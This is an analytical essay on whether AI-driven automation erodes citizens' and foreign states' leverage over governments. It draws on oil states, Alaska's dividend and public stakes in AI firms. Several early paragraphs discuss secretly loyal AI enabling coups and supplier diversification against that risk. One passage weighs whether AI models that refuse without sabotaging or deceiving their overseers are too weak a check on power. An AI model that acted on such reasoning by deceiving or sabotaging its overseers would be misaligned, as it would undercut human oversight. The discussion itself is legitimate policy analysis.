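Even without popular resistance, a ruler might face generals, companies, regional governments or a rival party with automated forces of their own. These rivals could play Weingast's game among themselves. Fearon notes that a small number of organized groups may coordinate better than a large public, because each can share information internally and see what the others do. But he adds that they may hold a ruler accountable only for how the ruler treats them. Rival elites could keep courts to settle their disputes and elections to take turns in power, while excluding most people from both. Britain's elections excluded most people in the decades after 1832.

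The state could also divide control of its AI systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of producing systems with a secret loyalty. With one supplier, the chance of a compromised force is 10%. With three equal suppliers whose systems fail independently, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8%. The benefit largely disappears if all three copy the same flawed model or if all their systems obey the same president. Systems from different suppliers would also have to be ready to stop one another, since a coup can succeed when other forces stand aside.

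O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a more direct answer in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents should be designed to obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it. Otherwise, they warn, AI agents could carry out illegal orders without question. They think the government should have to ensure that AI agents are designed this way before giving them important public powers, because punishing officials afterward may not work if a ruler has already seized power and can dismiss the prosecutors and judges.

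AI systems that follow the law might stop some illegal seizures of power more reliably than soldiers do, because nobody could bribe or frighten them. They would be less effective against a leader who changed the law first. Hugo Chávez's allies in Venezuela's legislature packed the supreme court, and AI systems that obeyed the new judges would have helped entrench the change. In a constitutional crisis, AI systems would also have to decide whose interpretation of the law to follow, and a ruler who could retrain them might choose for them.

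Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate social, military or economic control. It compares Claude to the "many hands" that such seizures have required in the past, and says Claude should refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether those seeking it use a fair process, act openly and remain subject to checks such as elections and courts.

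The constitution asks Claude to refuse without deceiving or sabotaging the people overseeing it, even when it thinks they are wrong. This restriction makes sense if AI models might have poor judgment, but it limits their value as a check. A model that declined to help would resemble the Korean soldiers who held back, not an army that defended parliament. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a government might buy a specialized model that follows different rules.

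OpenAI has a similar public document, its Model Spec. A 2025 version ruled out using its models for persecution, for mass surveillance or to erode civic participation. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people want. Models must also stay within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and the other values include minimizing harm and protecting human agency. If a president ordered a model to plan the arrest of opposition legislators, the instruction would be clear, so any refusal would have to come from the boundaries and the other values.

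Both documents describe how companies want their models to behave, so their value depends on how well training works and whether the companies keep the same rules. Outsiders can at least test a model against a public rule. Davidson and colleagues recommend such tests, along with checks for secret loyalties and security measures strong enough to stop even a company's own executives from tampering with its models.

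In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may give dictators a false picture of their own countries. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a system trained on what they say will repeat their omissions and mistakes. A ruler might therefore misjudge how many people hate him. This could help an uprising against a ruler who still needs people, but a ruler with reliable robots could survive many bad decisions.

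### Whether a supplier can act as a check

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an early test of whether an AI company can restrain a government. Anthropic refused to drop its conditions on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon and said the agreement included limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

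Anthropic could therefore refuse, but it could not stop the government from getting similar technology elsewhere. Competition between suppliers protects a country against one company secretly planning to seize power, but it also lets a government replace a company that refuses to cooperate. For refusal to work, most of the capable suppliers would have to insist on the same limits, much as Weingast's two groups have to resist together. The government could reward any company that dropped those limits, just as Weingast's ruler shares the proceeds with group B.

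Anthropic also challenged both designations in court. It won against one in California in August 2026, but on September 25 it lost in the appeals court against the other, which was made under a different law. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and as of mid-November the September ruling still stood, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The September ruling treated Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk, and that reasoning may matter more than the result. The reasoning is partly right, because an army needs to know that a supplier won't disable its systems in a war. A company that can veto military operations could also become a threat itself, and Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. But a supplier needs some continuing influence over its models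 to stop a government from misusing them after delivery. If governments exclude companies for having that influence, they will tend to buy systems whose suppliers cannot stop them from misusing those systems.

The dispute was about terms of use under a government that still answered to courts, so it is weak evidence of what a supplier could do during a coup. By then, the government might already have the models and the chips to run them. The models would refuse to help only if the company had built in that refusal beforehand and the government had not removed it.

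## How domestic checks bind promises to other states

Foreign governments cannot vote out or arrest the leading state's president, so if they rely on its promise to share the gains from AI, they are counting on people inside the country to punish a government that breaks it, and on their own ability to retaliate, for example by closing their markets. According to the fourth premise, the threat of domestic punishment makes such promises credible. But oil states make fewer binding commitments than their lack of democracy would predict, perhaps because they need so little from foreigners. The threat of foreign retaliation may therefore matter at least as much as the domestic threat.

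### When a leader pays

Suppose a leader decides each year whether to make the promised payment. Let *V* be the value of office to the leader and *E* the loss from foreign retaliation. Let *p* now stand for the chance that breaking the promise removes the leader, rather than the chance of winning a war. The leader pays if

cost of sharing ≤ *pV* + *E*

In the table, sharing costs 20, measured like *V* and *E* by how much the leader cares about it.

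| Situation | *p* | *V* | *E* | *pV* + *E* | Does the leader pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks work and foreigners can retaliate | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| Checks have decayed | 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 12.5 | No |
| Checks work but foreigners cannot retaliate | 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 15 | No |

In the third case the leader stops paying even though elections work as well as in the first. A 20% chance of removal is enough to make the leader pay when foreigners can impose a loss of 10, but it takes a 40% chance when they can't.

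AI could also raise *V*. The president of a dominant state might value office at 500, and then even a 5% risk of losing it would outweigh a cost of 20. But a leader who valued office that much would have more reason to rig the next election, which would lower *p*. The cost of sharing would also grow with the state's gains, because the state has promised a share of them rather than a fixed sum.

### Whether voters would punish a broken promise

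The theory of audience costs began as a theory about threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders decide at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down is punished politically at home, and the punishment grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who keeps escalating despite this risk is probably willing to fight, so each side learns how seriously to take the other.

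A president usually has to carry out a threat or drop it soon after making it, but a promise to share the gains from AI would have to be kept for decades, mostly by presidents who never made it. In 2014 President Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries limit climate change and adapt to it. The United States had paid $1 billion of this when President Trump stopped the payments in 2017. Trump had campaigned against the payments, so his supporters had little reason to accuse him of breaking a promise.

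Voters may also care more about the policy than about the promise. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, surveyed about 3,500 Americans on a president who restricted imports of metal brackets to protect jobs at an American company. Of those who heard only the argument for the restrictions, 68.8% approved, compared with 58.0% of those who also heard that the restrictions violated trade agreements and that Europe would sue. But people who already supported or opposed free trade barely reacted to this news, which had a clear effect only on those with no opinion about free trade.

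Most people would soon have a view about sending part of the country's AI income abroad every year, though few have one about metal brackets. If they disliked the payments, *p* could even be negative. Suppose paying made the leader 10 percentage points more likely to lose office. Breaking the promise would then bring a domestic benefit of 5, and *pV* + *E* would fall to 5, far below the cost of sharing.

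In a follow-up survey, Chaudoin found that people objected more to possible foreign retaliation and to breaking the law than to inconsistency itself. If voters punish broken promises mainly because they fear retaliation, *p* depends partly on *E*.

McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, built a formal model on a similar idea. Two states can cooperate or exploit each other every year. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. A state that exploits a cooperative partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with 1. If a leader cheats, the other state refuses to cooperate until that leader has gone. The citizens can then replace the leader, at a cost of *K*, and get cooperation back. They do so if

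*K* ≤ (*R* − *P*) × δ / (1 − δ)

Here *R* is what citizens get each year with cooperation, *P* is what they get without it, and δ is again the weight they give to next year. If δ is 0.9, citizens will give up as much as 9 to remove a leader who cheated. In this model they can remove a leader for breaking a promise even if they wanted it broken because cheating gave them 4 instead of 3 that year.

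AI could change both sides of this inequality. If foreign cooperation were worth only 0.1 a year to the leading state, its citizens would bear a cost of at most 0.9 to restore it. Automated police would raise *K* by making it more dangerous to drive out a leader who refused to leave. If the model is right, the third row of the earlier table is too optimistic, because it keeps *p* at 0.3 when *E* falls to zero, even though citizens would then have nothing to win back by removing the leader.

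McGillivray and Smith give Jordan as an example of foreigners punishing a leader rather than a country. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the 1991 Gulf War because King Hussein had not enforced sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, although Jordan's policies hardly changed. Jordanians had put up with the punishment for eight years because they had no easy way to replace a king. McGillivray and Smith's model also implies that this kind of punishment improves cooperation only if both governments answer to their citizens, so it would not strengthen a promise from the leading state to a dictatorship.

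Audience costs ultimately depend on the threat of removal from office. As in theories of self-enforcing democracy, voters can carry out that threat even if they have no jobs, provided that officials and soldiers will not help a defeated leader stay in power. Some autocrats face a similar threat from generals or party elites who can replace them. Automated forces that obeyed only the leader would protect him from both kinds of removal.

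### Legislatures and the money

Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that governments make more credible promises to other countries when legislatures take part in making them. Legislative debate shows those countries what legislators will accept, and legislators who agreed to a deal are less likely to block the laws and money it requires. She found that European Union members whose parliaments had more say over European policy tended to implement EU law better.

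A legislature can also break a promise itself. The United States joined the United Nations in 1945 under a treaty that the Senate approved almost unanimously and that obliges members to pay their assessed share of the budget. In the 1980s and 1990s Congress held back part of the American share to force the UN to change its spending, and by the UN's count the debt passed $1 billion. In 1999 the country came close to losing its vote in the General Assembly, the treaty's penalty for members that fall two years behind. Congress then agreed to pay most of the debt, on conditions that included a smaller American share. The threat of a penalty from abroad seems to have mattered even though every democratic check was working.

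The leading state's legislature could make default harder by writing the payments into permanent law, as Congress has done with interest on the national debt. Foreign governments would then receive the money every year unless legislators voted to stop the payments.

Legislatures are better at stopping a president from spending than at making one spend. In August 2025 President Trump told Congress that he would not spend several billion dollars of foreign aid that it had approved. He waited until so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. A federal judge ordered the government to spend the money, but the Supreme Court let the president withhold about $4 billion while the case continued.

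A legislature that wants the money paid can refuse to fund the president's own priorities or, as a last resort, impeach him. Neither step depends on citizens' taxes, but the first works only if treasury staff refuse to release money without the legislature's consent, and the second works only if officials stop obeying the president after he is removed.

### Courts

Domestic courts enforce domestic law, which often doesn't include promises to other countries. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners because the authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. But in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the ruling did not bind American courts, because Congress had not passed a law to put it into effect. Texas executed one of the prisoners,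 José Medellín, that August.

The leading state could avoid this problem by passing a law that entitled other governments to the payments and allowed them to sue. A later legislature could repeal the law, so a constitutional amendment would be safer but would need far more support to pass.

People often judge a court by whom it rules against. In 2011 the International Criminal Court began proceedings against six Kenyans over the violence that followed the country's 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll that Chaudoin cites, 82% of people in the Nyanza region were happy with the court's involvement, compared with 44% in the Central region, where some of the accused were popular. If a judge in the leading state ordered payments to unpopular foreign governments, voters could react similarly, and a president might find it easier to ignore a ruling that most of them disliked.

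A court's final sanction is an order to pay, backed by penalties for officials who disobey it. Courts can protect people with little leverage, including foreigners, because judges don't need the winning side to be economically useful. But the order works only if accounting officials send the money even when the president tells them not to.

### What foreigners can see

A free press and public accounts matter more when a state promises a share of its AI gains than when it promises a fixed sum, because somebody has to calculate the gains. Suppose the leading state owes 10% of its AI companies' profits. If the companies move half their profits into subsidiaries that the agreement does not cover, the government can pay 10% of the rest, which is 5% of the total, and say it has kept its word. Reporters, auditors and opposition politicians are the people most likely to expose this.

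Foreign criticism can then affect opinion inside the country. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz ran survey experiments with national samples of Americans about the Paris Agreement on climate change, which relies on social pressure for enforcement. People who read that other countries had shamed the United States were more supportive of complying. Shaming worked best against a country that had partly complied, so a government that underpaid might be easier to embarrass than one that had stopped paying altogether. But the experiments measured only what people said in surveys, and support for a climate target may be easier to change than support for yearly payments.

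Openness helps voters, courts and foreign governments see when to punish a broken promise, but it cannot impose the punishment itself. Journalists can expose broken promises even in a country that does not need most people's labor, as long as courts still protect the press. Foreign governments could also learn something from satellite images of data centers and power stations, which a president cannot easily censor. But if neither voters nor foreigners could punish the leading state, they would know about the broken promise and be unable to act on it.

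### Citizens who gain when the government pays

Voters have a stronger reason to defend a government's promise when their own money depends on it. The best-studied examples are people who lend to their own government. In *The Democratic Advantage*, Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue that lenders trust a government more when liberal institutions let them punish its leaders for defaulting. Such a government can borrow more at lower interest, and can spread the cost of a long conflict over many years instead of raising taxes sharply and damaging the economy. They use this to explain why Britain outlasted France in their rivalry from 1688 to 1815, and why the United States outlasted the Soviet Union.

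Their argument concerns lenders who have a say in the government that borrows from them. Stasavage (2015), in *What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt*, thinks this say mattered more than the quality of the institutions. In his data on long-term public debt for 31 European states and cities between 1250 and 1750, self-governing cities could typically borrow at interest rates about two percentage points lower than kingdoms could. The cities' assemblies met often and managed spending and debt directly, and he argues that they gave a privileged place to the merchants who held the debt. Other townspeople paid much of the tax that serviced it. He also argues that in the nineteenth century, parliamentary control improved a government's credit only while few people could vote.

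If Stasavage is right, the comparison with debt is discouraging for countries that hope to share in AI gains. They would be like creditors with no seats in the assembly, and the voters who controlled the assembly would have to pay them.

Elections, Congress and courts can all work and still not make a government keep a promise when more voters gain from breaking it. The United States sold bonds during the First World War that promised repayment in gold of a fixed value. In 1933, during the Depression, Congress canceled such promises, and the next year the government cut the dollar's value in gold by about 41%. Voters then gave the president's party larger majorities in both houses of Congress. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had no power to break its own promise to bondholders, but that the man who sued had not shown a loss and would get nothing extra, so the bondholders still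 did not get their gold. President Franklin Roosevelt had already drafted a speech explaining why he would not accept a ruling against the government.

Some promises to foreigners last longer because citizens profit from them. For decades American food aid was mainly crops the government bought from American farmers and moved largely on American ships, so farm groups and shipping companies defended it in Congress. The leading state could try something similar by paying its own citizens and foreign governments from one fund under one formula. A politician who wanted to cut the foreign payments would then have to change a law that also protected voters' income, though voters might agree if the change left more for them.

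Lenders can sue, vote against the government or refuse to lend again. Refusing to lend works only against a state that needs to borrow, and a government with large AI profits might not. Farmers and shipping companies would lose less influence if the state stopped needing to borrow, because their influence comes mainly from elections and lobbying. Like pensioners' influence, it lasts only while a government can lose an election.

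### What oil states have been willing to sign

Researchers can use oil states to compare the effect of democracy on foreign commitments with the effect of not needing foreigners. *Oil and International Cooperation* (Ross and Voeten 2015) covers more than 160 countries from 1970 to 2006, although its figures for membership of organizations stop in 2005. It focuses mainly on *costly* organizations, those that can bind or put pressure on their members, such as the European Union. The average country belonged to about 31.

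They compared each country with itself over time and removed changes that affected every country in the same year (country and year fixed effects). They classified a country as a major oil exporter if oil and gas made up at least half of its exports.

| Measure of commitment | Change for a major oil exporter | Change for a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of costly organizations joined | −0.92 | +0.36 |
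| Acceptance of international courts' authority (0 to 100) | −3.76 | +1.62 |
| Index of political ties with other countries | −3.11 | +1.54 |

On each measure, becoming a major oil exporter was associated with a loss of commitments more than twice as large as the gain associated with becoming a democracy. Neither effect is large compared with an average of 31 memberships. The gap between them nearly disappeared when Ross and Voeten measured oil dependence and democracy on finer scales instead of as yes or no. On those scales, a typical difference in oil dependence was associated with 0.28 fewer memberships, and a typical difference in democracy with 0.25 more. The oil result held when they excluded the Middle East and when they measured oil income per person instead of exports.

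Ross and Voeten's estimates account for how democratic each country was, so a lack of democracy cannot easily explain the oil result. They suggest that oil exporters have less need to make commitments. Most countries join trade bodies and accept outside judges partly to reassure foreign investors and open foreign markets. An oil exporter can usually attract investment and reach those markets without such concessions. Sudan, for example, was under UN and American sanctions during the war in Darfur, but state oil companies from China, India and Malaysia invested heavily and helped it triple its oil output.

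Ross and Voeten found some support for this explanation in investment treaties, which can require a government to let the World Bank's arbitration body settle its disputes with foreign companies. Oil exporters were less likely than other countries to accept that requirement when they would be receiving the investment. They did not avoid it when the treaty mainly bound their partners, so they seem to have been using their bargaining power rather than objecting to arbitration in principle. Trade barriers also fit the explanation. Of 32 countries that produced significant amounts of oil or gas, 22 restricted imports more than other countries restricted their exports, while the reverse was true of 33 of the 45 remaining countries. But these figures cover a single year, and Ross and Voeten call their evidence about causes only suggestive.

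Some oil exporters became more willing to join international agreements when they needed foreigners again. Indonesia and Malaysia had been unenthusiastic about free trade in Southeast Asia, but after oil prices fell they agreed to a regional free trade area in 1992. Between 1985 and 1999, as oil fell from 80% to 10% of its exports, Mexico joined the world trade system, a North American free trade agreement and more than twenty other economic agreements.

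Ross and Voeten's findings are only indirect evidence about whether the leading state would keep its promise, because they concern joining organizations rather than keeping promises to them. A government that expects to break an agreement may refuse to sign, so a country with few commitments might honor all of them. The leading state, by contrast, would have good reason to sign early and default later. The findings do suggest that the fourth premise leaves out something important, because a state's need for foreigners affects its commitments even after allowing for democracy.

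### Norway's voters

A country with working checks may still not want to commit itself, as Norway shows. Its government applied to join what is now the European Union, and voters rejected membership in 1972, a year after oil production began. After years of low oil prices, the government applied again in 1992. Voters rejected membership again in 1994, by which time new fields had raised exports to record levels. Ross and Voeten cite research by Moses and Jenssen, who think oil made the refusal safer because Europe needed Norway's oil too much to shut out its exports.

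Many Norwegians also opposed membership because they wanted to protect their farms and fishing grounds or distrusted rule from Brussels, and oil income was still small in 1972. Both votes were close, with 53.5% against membership in the first and 52.2% in the second. Norway had never agreed to join, so it broke no promise by staying out.

Norway provides nearly all of a fund for poorer EU members, worth hundreds of millions of euros a year, as part of the European Economic Area arrangement that gives it access to the EU's single market. It has strong courts and free elections, and these checks may be part of the reason it has kept paying. But Norway also sells most of its exports to EU countries, which could restrict that trade if it stopped.

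### Promises that oil states broke

Jensen and Johnston (2011), in *Political Risk, Reputation, and the Resource Curse*, studied contracts between governments and foreign investors. A government that seizes a company's assets damages its own reputation. Jensen and Johnston argue that a resource-rich government cares less about this damage and so will break more contracts, including contracts outside the oil industry. Using data from political risk insurers, they found much higher risk in economies that depended on natural resources. This evidence is closer to the leading state's case than evidence about joining organizations, because these governments had already made their promises. But risk ratings don't measure how many contracts were broken, and a resource-dependent country may look risky for other reasons.

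Venezuela broke contracts openly. Its government seized 1,087 companies between 2004 and 2011, including operations of the oil companies ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips. When an international panel ruled in ExxonMobil's favor, the government said it would not comply, and it later left the World Bank's arbitration body. Bolivia and Ecuador, which also exported petroleum, left over similar disputes. But foreign companies kept investing in Venezuelan oil, and the country attracted major new projects in 2011. Ross and Voeten suggest that investors accepted exceptional risk because they hoped for exceptional profits. In the model's terms, *E* was small. By then Hugo Chávez had also weakened the courts and legislature, so *p* was probably small too, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

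Scholars disagree in a similar way about oil states' use of force. When the political scientist Cullen Hendrix asked three other scholars about this, Jeff Colgan argued that oil income frees autocrats from accountability at home and pays for large armies, a combination he calls petro-aggression. His explanation depends on a low *p*. Hendrix found that oil states become more aggressive when oil prices are high, but Colgan doubted that the link was strong, because a leader who loses popularity when prices fall may seek a success abroad.

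*Oil, Blood, and Strategy* (De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie 2011) offers an explanation based on a low *E*. Powerful countries need steady supplies of oil, so they protect exporters from attack and overlook their minor offenses. In the paper's data, oil exporters were slightly more likely than other states to start low-level disputes with countries that did not export oil, but fought fewer wars.

Iraq went beyond what oil importers would overlook when it invaded Kuwait, another oil exporter, in 1990. A US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, while George H. W. Bush, who had defeated him, lost the next American election because of a weak economy. Foreign force ended the occupation without any help from Iraqi voters, but it would be much harder to use against the leading state.

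### A state that needs neither its citizens nor foreigners

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that advanced AI could end both kinds of dependence. Its argument about domestic politics resembles Drago and Laine's. It also argues that a country overwhelmingly more productive than others would gain less from trade, and so have less reason to support international rules. The essay contrasts *maritime* powers, which live by trade and want common rules to protect it, with *continental* powers, which try to be self-sufficient. AI could shift the leading state from maritime to continental. The author calls the argument "fairly speculative".

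The argument about trade needs some correction. The essay predicts that AI will erode other countries' *comparative advantage*, their ability to make some goods while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. But a country can be worse at making everything and still have a comparative advantage. Suppose the leading state has 1,000 factories, each of which can make 10 robots or 20 tons of food a year. A small partner has one factory, which can make 1 robot or 4 tons of food a year. To make a ton of food, the leading state gives up half a robot and the partner gives up a quarter of one, so both gain if they trade at 0.4 robots a ton. The partner gets 1.6 robots for its 4 tons, rather than the 1 robot it could make itself.

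The leading state also gains, but only 0.4 robots, compared with the 10,000 it could make. If 100 such partners all stopped trading with it, it would lose 40 robots, while each partner would lose more than a third of its income. Trade can therefore benefit everyone even when the threat to cut it off gives the partners almost no leverage over the leading state.

Some foreign suppliers are harder to replace than a food exporter. Today the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, and the machines that print their finest patterns come from a single Dutch company. As long as the leading state needed these suppliers, they could impose a loss on it far larger than their share of its trade. Forethought argues, conversely, that a leading AI project will have more power over the rest of the world if it can keep improving its AI without outside help. The leading state would have good reason to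 seek that independence, because a supplier able to enforce the promise could also demand other things.

The two kinds of dependence need not end together. If the leading state automated its workforce and its army but still relied on foreign chipmakers, those chipmakers could enforce the promise without help from voters. In the earlier example, a threatened loss of 20 would be enough to make a leader keep the promise even if nothing could remove that leader from office. If the chance of removal fell to 5% and foreigners could no longer retaliate, the leader would keep the promise only if sharing cost 2.5 or less.

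## What could replace labor as the basis of citizens' leverage

Proposals for preserving citizens' leverage when their work no longer provides it include yearly payments to everyone, shares in AI companies, and technology that keeps people worth employing. One test of each proposal is whether it gives citizens something they can withhold. Bus drivers can withhold their work, but someone who lives on a government payment could only refuse the payment, which would save the government money.

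*The benevolence of the butcher* applies much the same test to a universal income funded by a tax on capital, an idea promoted by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The essay argues that strikes are pointless once AI can do almost everyone's job, because "you can't withdraw labour no one wants". One answer is that governments collect taxes by force, so nobody has to rely on the kindness of AI companies, and citizens can still vote. Alaska's experience shows how well votes alone can protect a payment.

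### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Legislators cannot spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but they can spend its income. In 1980 the legislature abolished the state income tax and voted to pay residents a yearly dividend from the fund.

Alaska's first plan for paying dividends from its Permanent Fund would have given residents $50 for every year they had lived there since it became a state in 1959, so those who had been there longest would have received about twenty times as much as newcomers. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982, and everyone eligible got $1,000 instead. Under the formula for later dividends, the state took 21% of the fund's total income over the previous five years and divided half of that amount among eligible residents. If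 the fund had earned $3 billion in each of those years and 630,000 people qualified, each would have received $2,500.

Alaska's legislators followed the Permanent Fund's dividend formula for more than three decades. Alaskans defended the fund too, and in a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed spending some of its earnings on government.

After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker used his veto in 2016 to cut that year's total dividend payout from about $1.36 billion to $696 million, which left $1,022 for each person. He said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends, the Associated Press (2017) reported. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula transferred the money automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution forbids reserving state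 revenue for a particular purpose, and the judges held that the 1976 exception did not cover the legislature's use of the fund's income. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, which the governor can veto.

The formula is still in state law, but legislators no longer follow it. Walker abandoned his reelection campaign in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised full dividends. He proposed them in all eight of his budgets, according to the Juneau Independent, but the legislature usually approved much less. In 2021 he vetoed the whole dividend, about $1,100 a person, and legislators had to approve a new one.

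In April 2026 an Alaska House committee added a dividend of roughly $3,800 to its draft budget. Paying it would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026) and required a three-quarters vote. Residents eventually got $1,000 plus $200 toward energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The dividend formula would have given them about $3,650, according to a budget document from the Alaska Legislature.

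Alaskans have competitive elections and independent courts, and they elected a governor who campaigned on the dividend, yet they received less than a third of the dividend set by the formula. Inflation has reduced its value further, since $1,000 now buys about a third of what it bought in 1982. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the dividend, also covers 50–60% of state operations in an ordinary year, the Chilkat Valley News reports, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money.

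Voters have still protected part of the dividend. The state has paid one every year since 1982, and since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. But the principal has much stronger protection. The fund holds more than $80 billion, and legislators can't spend the principal unless voters agree to change the constitution. The dividend was set only by an ordinary law, which failed to protect the full amount during a severe budget shortage.

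### Paying out the money and taxing it back

Some economists want to turn payments like Alaska's into a source of accountability. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian, in *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse* (2003), proposed that Nigeria distribute its oil revenue directly to its people. The country had earned about $350 billion from oil since 1965, but the share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day had risen from about 36% in 1970 to nearly 70% in 2000. Shantayanan Devarajan and colleagues, in *Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies* (2011), proposed that governments also tax part of the money back to pay for public services. Citizens would then know how much revenue the government had and care more about how it was spent.

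The obvious objection is that a government does not depend on people for money it has just given them. Suppose it receives $10,000 of AI income per adult, pays it all out and asks for $4,000 back. If people refuse to pay, it can send them only $6,000 the next year. In the earlier example, this would be like the ruler being able to take all of the merchants' silver without consulting them.

Alaska's legislators did almost exactly this. In 2026 they cut each dividend by about $2,650, saving more than $1.5 billion, when they could have paid the full dividend and introduced an income tax to recover some of it. The cut had the same effect as a tax of that size on every eligible resident, including children, but residents had no return to file and no tax bill they could refuse to pay.

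Experiments suggest that a government that paid out AI income and then taxed some of it back might face a more watchful public. In the Ugandan experiment described earlier, the simulated tax made people more demanding even though it took money the researchers had just given them. The finding by de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues about people's sense of ownership also supports this. But these experiments measured what citizens demanded, not whether a government that didn't need their cooperation would meet those demands.

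The government would depend on taxpayers only if it could not reduce the payments they receive. An independent trustee could pay citizens first, and the government would then have to collect its tax from millions of separate accounts. If a third of taxpayers refused, it would be short of money until it forced them to pay. Citizens would have this leverage only while the trustee stayed independent, and a ruler could end that independence by replacing the trustee. As with the merchants, AI that made taxes easier to collect would weaken citizens' leverage.

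### Shares in AI companies

A public stake in AI companies has become a serious proposal in the United States. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would start with money from AI companies and pay dividends to Americans, according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*. In June, President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving the public equity in them, although no legal mechanism for this existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

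Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill as a one-time levy of 50% of the stock of "systemically important" AI companies, paid into a public fund. The government would vote those shares and fill half the seats on each company's board, so it could block decisions it thought harmful.

A 5% stake would pay people very little at first. At the $850 billion valuation Stan gives for OpenAI, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, the limit Alaska sets on withdrawals from its fund, each person would get about $6 a year. A 50% stake would pay each person about $60. These sums would matter only if AI companies became many times more valuable, which is the situation the proposals are meant for.

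Citizens' leverage depends more on who votes the shares than on the size of the dividend. If the government votes them, citizens receive money and the government gains power over the companies. For example, a government with half the seats on Anthropic's board might have blocked the company's conditions on military use from the inside, and no judge would have had to rule on the dispute. A public stake would also make AI income more like oil income after governments took control of the oil companies, which is when Andersen and Ross found oil most harmful to democracy. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security technologist Schneier agrees with Sanders that the concentration of power is AI's most urgent risk but rejects his remedy.

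Universal Asset Owners suggests that if citizens hold a small stake in a company, the company could become harder to attack politically and harder to tax heavily. Voters might then lose more in tax revenue than they gained in dividends.

Citizens would have something to withhold if they voted the shares themselves. If they held 51% of the votes in every company able to supply AI for policing, and each company needed shareholders' approval for such a contract, a president who wanted the system would have to persuade them. Towns could hold some of the shares, which would fit Myerson's argument for stronger local institutions. But shareholders' votes count only if courts enforce them, and a government that already had a copy of the model might not need the company.

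*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public fund that would gradually acquire shares in companies. Companies that received large public research grants, computing power or government contracts would give the fund 1–5% of their equity. The fund would also get part of a tax on automated production, with lower rates for companies that trained workers or shared ownership with their employees. Some of the fund's returns would go to every citizen, and some to displaced workers, public services and education. This would spread the income, but receiving it would not by itself give citizens leverage over the state.

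People can also lose shares they own individually. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of businessmen ended up controlling much of the country's industry. Drago and Laine blame the speed of Russia's transition. They note that Vladimir Putin later used these oligarchs' concentrated power to entrench himself, then eventually freed himself from them. A ban on selling the shares would prevent citizens from losing them this way, but it would also stop poor families from raising money from them in an emergency.

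Even if no one sold their shares, differences in saving would concentrate ownership again. Suppose two families start with equal shares that return 10% a year, and one reinvests all its returns while the other spends half. After 30 years, the first family is four times as rich. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that once capital can fully replace labor, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved and invested most successfully, or to their heirs. He thinks that essentially only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. A one-time distribution of shares would therefore require continuing taxes afterward, and citizens would need political power to keep those taxes in place.

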